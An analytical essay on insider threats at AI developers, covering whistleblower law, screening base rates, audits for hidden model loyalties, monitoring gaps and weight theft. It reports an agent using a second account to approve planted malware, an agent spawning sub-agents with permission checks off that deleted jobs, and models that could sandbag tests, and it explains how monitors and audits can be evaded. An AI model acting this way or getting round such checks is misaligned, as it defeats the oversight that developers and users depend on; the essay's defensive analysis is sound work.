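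Investigators can learn more from what somebody disclosed than from how secretive they were. A person warning about weak monitoring needs to describe the weakness but rarely needs to hand over source code. The recipient also matters, because an evaluator under contract already has some right to the information, an independent researcher has less, and a competitor or foreign government has none. Investigators should also ask whether the person first tried an internal channel, and whether that channel led to the managers they were complaining about. According to the House members' letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship models on time. An employee who got that answer might reasonably tell somebody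 else.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking by themselves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90 per cent of leakers and 50 per cent of honest safety researchers use them. If an investigator thought there was a 5 per cent chance that an employee was a leaker, finding disappearing messages would raise it to only about 9 per cent. But they make it harder for an honest employee to prove what the messages contained. A company could give staff an approved encrypted channel to outside evaluators, with a third party keeping copies that neither side could delete.

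The security team should establish what information left the company and who received it. A panel that doesn't report to management should then decide whether the disclosure was a legitimate warning, and the company should need the panel's agreement before dismissing anyone who has raised a safety concern. A spy could pose as a whistleblower to gain time, so the company should be able to suspend the person's access immediately while continuing to pay them.

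### What whistleblower law covers

Ordinary American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many AI risks are not yet illegal. It describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

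Retaliation is also hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to her dismissal.

California's SB 53 goes further than ordinary law by protecting some reports of catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whom an executive asked to slip a preference into the reward code might not qualify. The danger must also be capable of killing or seriously injuring more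 than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, so a model that quietly slanted policy papers might not count.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. It doesn't list independent researchers or evaluators. An employee who warned one of them might therefore have to rely on other laws for protection, even if the warning was accurate.

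As of August 2026, Congress was still considering proposals, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, which would protect contractors and cover reports of serious dangers that broke no law. The bill defines a security vulnerability in terms of people acquiring AI technology by theft or other means, so someone reporting secret tampering would have to rely on its other provisions. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors and suppliers' staff, who report breaches of the AI Act.

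### Screening and false accusations

Hostile insiders are rare, so even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are hostile, and a screening program flags 80 per cent of hostile people and 1 per cent of honest ones. It will flag 4 hostile employees and about 50 honest ones, so 93 per cent of the people flagged will be innocent. If the company runs the program every month and the errors are independent, it will flag about 570 honest employees at least once in a year.

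The best-known evidence on screening concerns the polygraph. The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), imagined 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 were spies. A test strict enough to catch 8 of them would also fail about 1,600 honest people. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 honest people but miss 8 spies. The council assumed a more accurate test than it thought likely in practice. American law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but software that scores employees' behaviour has the same problem when offenders are rare.

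Counterintelligence investigations have missed real spies and suspected innocent officers. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. In the late 1990s the FBI, looking for another mole, settled on a different CIA officer, Brian Kelley. He passed a polygraph test, but the investigators still suspected him and the CIA put him on leave. The real spy was Robert Hanssen, who worked for the FBI.

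Monitoring people's actions has a somewhat better record at AI companies than assessing their character. Google noticed Ding's later uploads after missing the larger theft, and a physical search found the recorder at OpenAI. No public account suggests that personality tests or background checks exposed any of the insiders at AI companies.

Studies of ordinary workplaces suggest that monitoring can reduce misconduct or increase it. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) found that theft-detection software in 392 American restaurants cut identifiable theft by 22 per cent. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) found that people who knew their employer was monitoring them cheated more in an experiment, apparently because they felt less responsible for their behaviour. Neither study involved spies, and the results may differ partly because of what the employer watches.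 Restaurant staff expect somebody to check the till but may resent a record of everything they do. AI companies should therefore find it easier to justify logging every change to the training data than searching personal phones.

A screening alert should lead first to a discreet check of the relevant logs. A second, independent test as accurate as the first would also flag about 3 of the 4 hostile suspects and perhaps one of the 50 honest ones. But tests based on the same information, such as unusual working hours, tend to make the same mistakes.

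### Suspicion by nationality

Insider threats can come from domestic as well as foreign staff. Ding is a Chinese citizen and Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, and a government can put pressure on citizens whose families live under its control, so companies are tempted to watch foreign staff more closely. But Ames, Hanssen and Snowden were all born in the United States, and the ByteDance intern worked for a company from his own country.

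Nationality is a poor filter even if the risk is higher for one group. Suppose 200 of a company's 5,000 employees come from a country whose citizens have a 1 in 100 chance of being hostile, compared with 1 in 1,000 for everyone else. About 2 of those 200 would be hostile, along with about 5 of the other 4,800. A company that watched only the 200 would suspect 198 innocent people and miss most of the hostile ones. A foreign service that learned of the policy would recruit someone from outside that group.

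The American government's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the harm such a focus can do. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted, though many cases were still open, and only 19 of 77 cases involved a charge of economic espionage. In a later survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate these figures, but losing even a small share of these researchers could hurt AI companies. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in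 the United States.

Hunting for traitors can also stop an organisation from doing its work. In the 1960s James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that Soviet agents had penetrated the agency. His search ruined the careers of several loyal officers. The CIA's operations against the Soviet Union also slowed badly, because staff distrusted the sources they were supposed to recruit. Congress later passed a law to compensate some of the officers.

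Thorough vetting takes time even when nobody is accused of anything. A Top Secret clearance has recently taken the US government about eight months, and an AI company that made each new engineer wait that long might release several models in the meantime. The company could instead reserve such vetting for the few people who can override other controls, including its executives. For everyone else, it could rely mainly on rules such as two-person review, which apply to every change and don't require anyone to guess who is a spy.

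## Which safety claims survive

Rules such as two-person review protect the evidence behind what a developer tells customers, regulators and its own board about a model. The developer can test each claim by asking how many insiders would have to be hostile for it to be false without anybody noticing. Some claims can withstand several hostile insiders, but one is enough to undermine the claim that a model has no hidden loyalty.

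### Counting the people behind a claim

The developer first states the claim precisely enough to be falsifiable. It then lists the evidence for the claim, along with the trusted base of each item. Next, it looks for the smallest group of insiders who could make the claim false while all the evidence stayed favourable. If that group has *b* members, the claim survives up to *b* − 1 compromised insiders.

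Suppose a company claims that nobody has secretly changed its reward code. Its evidence is a log of changes and a weekly comparison of file hashes. Alice, Bob and Carol can all edit the code. Alice and Bob can each alter the log, and Bob and Carol can each falsify the comparison. Bob can change the code and falsify both pieces of evidence alone, so *b* is 1. Taking away Bob's access to the log would raise *b* to 2, because an attack would then need Alice to alter the log and Bob or Carol to falsify the comparison. Adding a third check that Bob also ran would leave *b* at 1.

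The developer should count people, not accounts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested several models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one agent proposed a change containing hidden malware to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

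The table applies the method to five common claims, assuming that the developer uses the best safeguards now available.

| Claim | One compromised insider | Several working together |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a particular dangerous capability | Survives if a second team tests it | Survives if at least one honest, competent team tests the right model |
| The model has no hidden loyalty | Fails | Fails |
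| The deployed weights are the tested ones | Survives if no one person can sign a release or switch off the check | Survives until the group includes enough signers and can also mislead the auditor |
| Monitoring would catch serious misconduct | Fails for any work the monitors don't cover | Fails |
| Nobody can steal the weights | Fails, although two-person approval blocks the simplest thefts | Fails |

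### Missing capabilities and matching weights

The claim that a model lacks a capability can survive *k* hostile testers if *k* + 1 competent teams test it, because at least one team will have no hostile tester and one verified success disproves the claim. An engineer who supplies the model to every team could defeat this by giving them all a weaker version, so each team has to check the model's hash against a signed record. A model that deliberately did badly could also mislead every team.

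A claim about a model's capabilities also needs a date. Delaney and colleagues argue that safety arguments based on what a model can't do are the most likely to weaken over time, because models keep improving. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated: models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress. A saturated test can't show that a model lacks the ability, even if the testers are honest.

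A developer claiming that the deployed weights are the tested ones has to consider ways around each safeguard. Suppose a release needs two of three signing keys, the servers refuse unsigned weights, and an auditor compares a sample of customers' answers with the approved model's. Attackers could recruit two key holders and the auditor, which takes three people. But if one administrator can switch off the signature check, they need only that administrator and the auditor, so *b* is 2. Requiring a second person's approval to switch off the check raises *b* to 3.

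Even then, *b* depends on how the attackers use the substituted model. If they use it to answer only one customer, the auditor's sample will probably miss it, so they don't need the auditor's help. Attestation would protect that customer better than the audit.

### How much a passed audit is worth

A single insider who contributes poisoned data may be able to give a model a hidden loyalty. They might not need an accomplice among the auditors, because an honest audit can easily miss the loyalty.

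Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its model has a hidden loyalty, and its audit catches 30 per cent of models that have one and never flags a model that doesn't. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would have a hidden loyalty. The audit would catch 60 of them and pass the other 140, along with the 9,800 that have none. A model that passes therefore still has a 140/9,940, or about 1.4 per cent, chance of having a hidden loyalty.

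If an insider could turn a failed audit into a pass half the time, another 30 disloyal models would pass, and the chance that a passing model is disloyal would rise to 170/9,970, or about 1.7 per cent. If the insider could always do this, every model would pass and the chance would be 2 per cent, the same as before the audit.

In general, if *p* is the chance before the audit, *d* the share of disloyal models the audit catches, and *f* the chance that an insider falsifies a failed result, the chance after a pass is

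*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)) / (1 − *pd*(1 − *f*)).

The table uses the same 2 per cent starting point for better audits.

| Share of disloyal models the audit catches | Chance of a loyalty after an honest pass | If an insider falsifies half of failures | If an insider falsifies all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 2% |

Falsifying the results of a weak audit makes little difference, because a pass is weak evidence of safety anyway. But if an audit catches 99 per cent of unsafe models, an insider who can hide half the failures raises the share that pass from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Developers will therefore need to protect audit results more carefully as audits improve.

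At present, preventing tampering may help more than auditing for it. If two-person review and good data records halved the starting chance of tampering to 1 per cent, the chance would be lower without any audit than it was after a passed audit in the first example. A passed audit would then reduce it further, to 0.7 per cent.

The 30 per cent figure is generous for an auditor with no leads. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, questioning revealed nothing until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured. Nine independent audits that each caught 30 per cent would bring the chance below 0.1 per cent, but similar audits tend to miss the same models.

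The developer should also estimate *f* on the assumption that somebody has planted a loyalty in the model. An intelligence service that had planted one would have good reason to recruit an auditor too, so the chance of a falsified result is probably higher for a disloyal model than for a typical one.

A developer could claim only that it found no hidden loyalty using an audit that catches about 30 per cent of the loyalties its testers plant. That claim can hold even if someone on the training team is compromised, provided that other people run the audit and measure how well it works. Because the claim includes the detection rate, customers can also see that a pass is weak evidence that the model has no hidden loyalty.

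### Monitoring gaps that nobody planned

The claim that monitoring would catch serious misconduct can be false even without a hostile insider, because a monitor can't flag work it doesn't read. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the AI supervisor watching its coding agents caught 91 per cent of 187 staged attacks. That figure measures how well the supervisor recognises an attack it reads, but catching misconduct also depends on how much of the agents' work it reads.

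Monitoring coverage varied widely at the time of Anthropic's next report, in August. One monitor read every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. A second monitor sampled 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic covered by the second monitor, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If an attack took 50 separate requests, a 0.2 per cent sample would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the monitor would still have to recognise it as part of an attack.

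A second stage filters what the monitors flag to remove false alarms before anyone reads the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real cases.

In a letter to Anthropic, U.S. Rep. Casar's office says that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have found the incidents.

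One insider could have exploited these gaps without touching the monitor. In February, a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the supervisor, some because they worked with private user data. A hostile employee could give the same reason. In another incident, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone, and it believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

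A lack of alerts from a monitor is especially weak evidence that nothing went wrong if one person can switch off both the safeguard and its log. From May 2025 to April 2026, a single setting switched off both for the contractors who rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges without the filters that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic conceded that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the firms supplying these contractors. Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards, and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

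Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says that the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also says that the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The broader claim would survive one hostile insider only if those controls also stopped employees from doing so deliberately.

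### Weights that nobody can steal

No developer can honestly claim that its weights are impossible to steal. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly RAND's third security level, which should stop cybercrime groups and ordinary insiders but not a state. An insider with a state's help has both the employee's access and the state's hacking tools.

Anthropic's controls make model weights harder to steal. They include approval by a second employee for access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. In a hypothetical case, copying a two-terabyte model over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. An administrator who raised the limit a hundredfold would cut that to about four and a half hours, so changing the limit should also require two people.

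Outsiders can't work out *b* for Anthropic's weights from its published reports. The August report lists ten controls and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. In the same report, Anthropic says it expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds data centres with uneven security, attackers gain better tools, and other ways of extracting a model's abilities become unavailable.

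A developer could instead claim that no single employee can copy the weights through its approved tools. This claim is narrow enough for an outside team to test, and it can survive one compromised insider. It probably fails if one compromised insider requests access and another approves it.

### The insiders that developers exclude

Anthropic says openly which insiders its security doesn't cover. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it applies to its more capable models, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, according to its change log (2026), Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

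The February 2026 report uses the word "sophisticated" misleadingly, applying it to anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that handle model weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal or alter the weights. A separate exclusion covers states that target the company, including by compromising its staff. In August Anthropic kept both exclusions and said that no frontier developer could yet defend against such attackers.

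Anthropic's analysis of misalignment also sets hostile insiders aside. Its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes harm that people intend. The August report considers "engineered" misalignment, which somebody installs deliberately, for example by poisoning data, but rates the risk as low and leaves it out of the rest of the analysis. According to Mowshowitz, part of the argument is that people who alter a model probably wouldn't intend a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse. This reply is convincing, particularly for secret loyalties. An executive who installed one to get favourable policy papers might not mean to leave a government dependent on a compromised adviser.

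Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole. The standard would apply once AI could replace a company's whole research staff or was probably doubling the pace of AI progress. A developer would then have to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the greatest access wouldn't get significant help from its systems in causing a catastrophe. The developer would have to account for unauthorised changes to models and restrict staff "up to and including the company's CEO".

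Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because if careful companies stopped to add protections, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is reasonable for long pauses in development but weaker for restraints on a chief executive, since a company could require a board member's signature for a few sensitive actions without falling far behind.

The chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on each of Anthropic's risk reports, so the trusted base for a report includes the person the report's stricter standard would restrain. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions. The company's oversight trust may also request a review, but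 it didn't request one for the August report.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind say less about hostile employees in the passages that Delaney and colleagues cite. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says safeguards must be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", which is broader than Anthropic's security standard. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes OpenAI for giving few details about the extra security it would apply to its riskiest internal models. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes measures for internal use where a model might undermine human control, which concerns AI insiders more than human ones. None of these statements specifies how many compromised insiders the safeguards should withstand.

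### Legal duties on insider threats

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct rule. Companies that sign it must "protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves out of the company or commit sabotage. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act. Delaney and colleagues add that the Act's coverage of models used only inside a company is less clear.

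California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

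These state laws require companies to describe and follow their plans, but they set no minimum standard for what a plan must achieve. A company could probably comply even if its plan openly excluded threats from its most privileged employees. It would face more legal risk if it promised protection against them and didn't provide it, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the promise narrow.

### A proposal for reporting insider risk

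In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed a single format for risk reports that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. The developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a model internally is acceptably safe. The safety case would contain separate arguments about misbehaving AI models and hostile people, each covering means, motive and opportunity.

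| | Evidence about hostile insiders |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more an internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs, security violations, and the number of people flagged as concerns |
| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access, what the company logs, which actions need several approvals, and the results of mock insider attacks |

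The company would update the report within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined the argument, and otherwise report every three months. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

The section on hostile people would go in the confidential annex for regulators, since details of access rules, monitoring and vetting could help a hostile employee. Companies rarely publish the results of tests on their defences for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues would publish more of the section on AI misbehaviour, but they warn that models might read it.

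Keeping an annex confidential protects less than it seems to if many staff can read it. Anthropic removed the simplest ways to disable its monitoring from the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. But its policy is to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. If one employee in a thousand were hostile, a group of 200 would have about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. The company could reduce this risk by fixing the simplest weaknesses before it circulates the report, or by showing the pages that describe them only to a smaller group that includes people outside management.

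Delaney and colleagues count a low number of flagged employees as reassuring when vetting is thorough, but a company that is bad at finding hostile insiders would also flag few people. They also want developers to compare an internal model's risk with that of public models and tools. This comparison works well for misuse, where the question is how much extra help an employee gets, but less well for tampering, because a secretly loyal model is dangerous even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

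The annex would be more useful if it gave *b* for each important claim and listed the jobs held by the smallest group that could defeat that claim. A regulator could then ask a company why one administrator can defeat a claim that is supposed to take three people to defeat.

### If no claim is safe

With enough hostile insiders, every claim in the first table fails. At the extreme, where everyone is hostile, including the auditors and the chip's manufacturer, the assumption can't help anyone choose between claims, because no evidence can be trusted and every design looks equally bad.

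A developer avoids this by choosing *k* for each claim before looking at the evidence. The choice should depend on how much harm a false claim would do and how hard it would be to recruit the people involved. Planning for one hostile insider might be enough for a model that summarises meetings, but planning for three, including an executive, seems more sensible for a model that writes its successor's training data.

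Losing the evidence for a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false. When an insider could always falsify the audit, the chance of a hidden loyalty stayed at 2 per cent, the same as before the audit. The developer could still decide whether that risk was acceptable for the model's intended job.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that developers may never be certain of a model's integrity. They recommend AI control partly for this reason, since monitoring and restricting a model can limit the damage even if it is disloyal. Control has its own trusted base, but the developer can staff it with different people. Suppose one insider can plant a loyalty, and two others would have to cooperate to stop the monitors from catching the model when it acts. One person could then invalidate the claim that the model has no hidden loyalty, but it would take three to invalidate the claim that a hidden loyalty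 wouldn't cause serious harm. This requires monitors that cover the work and recognise the harm, which the incidents of 2026 suggest developers are still some way from having.
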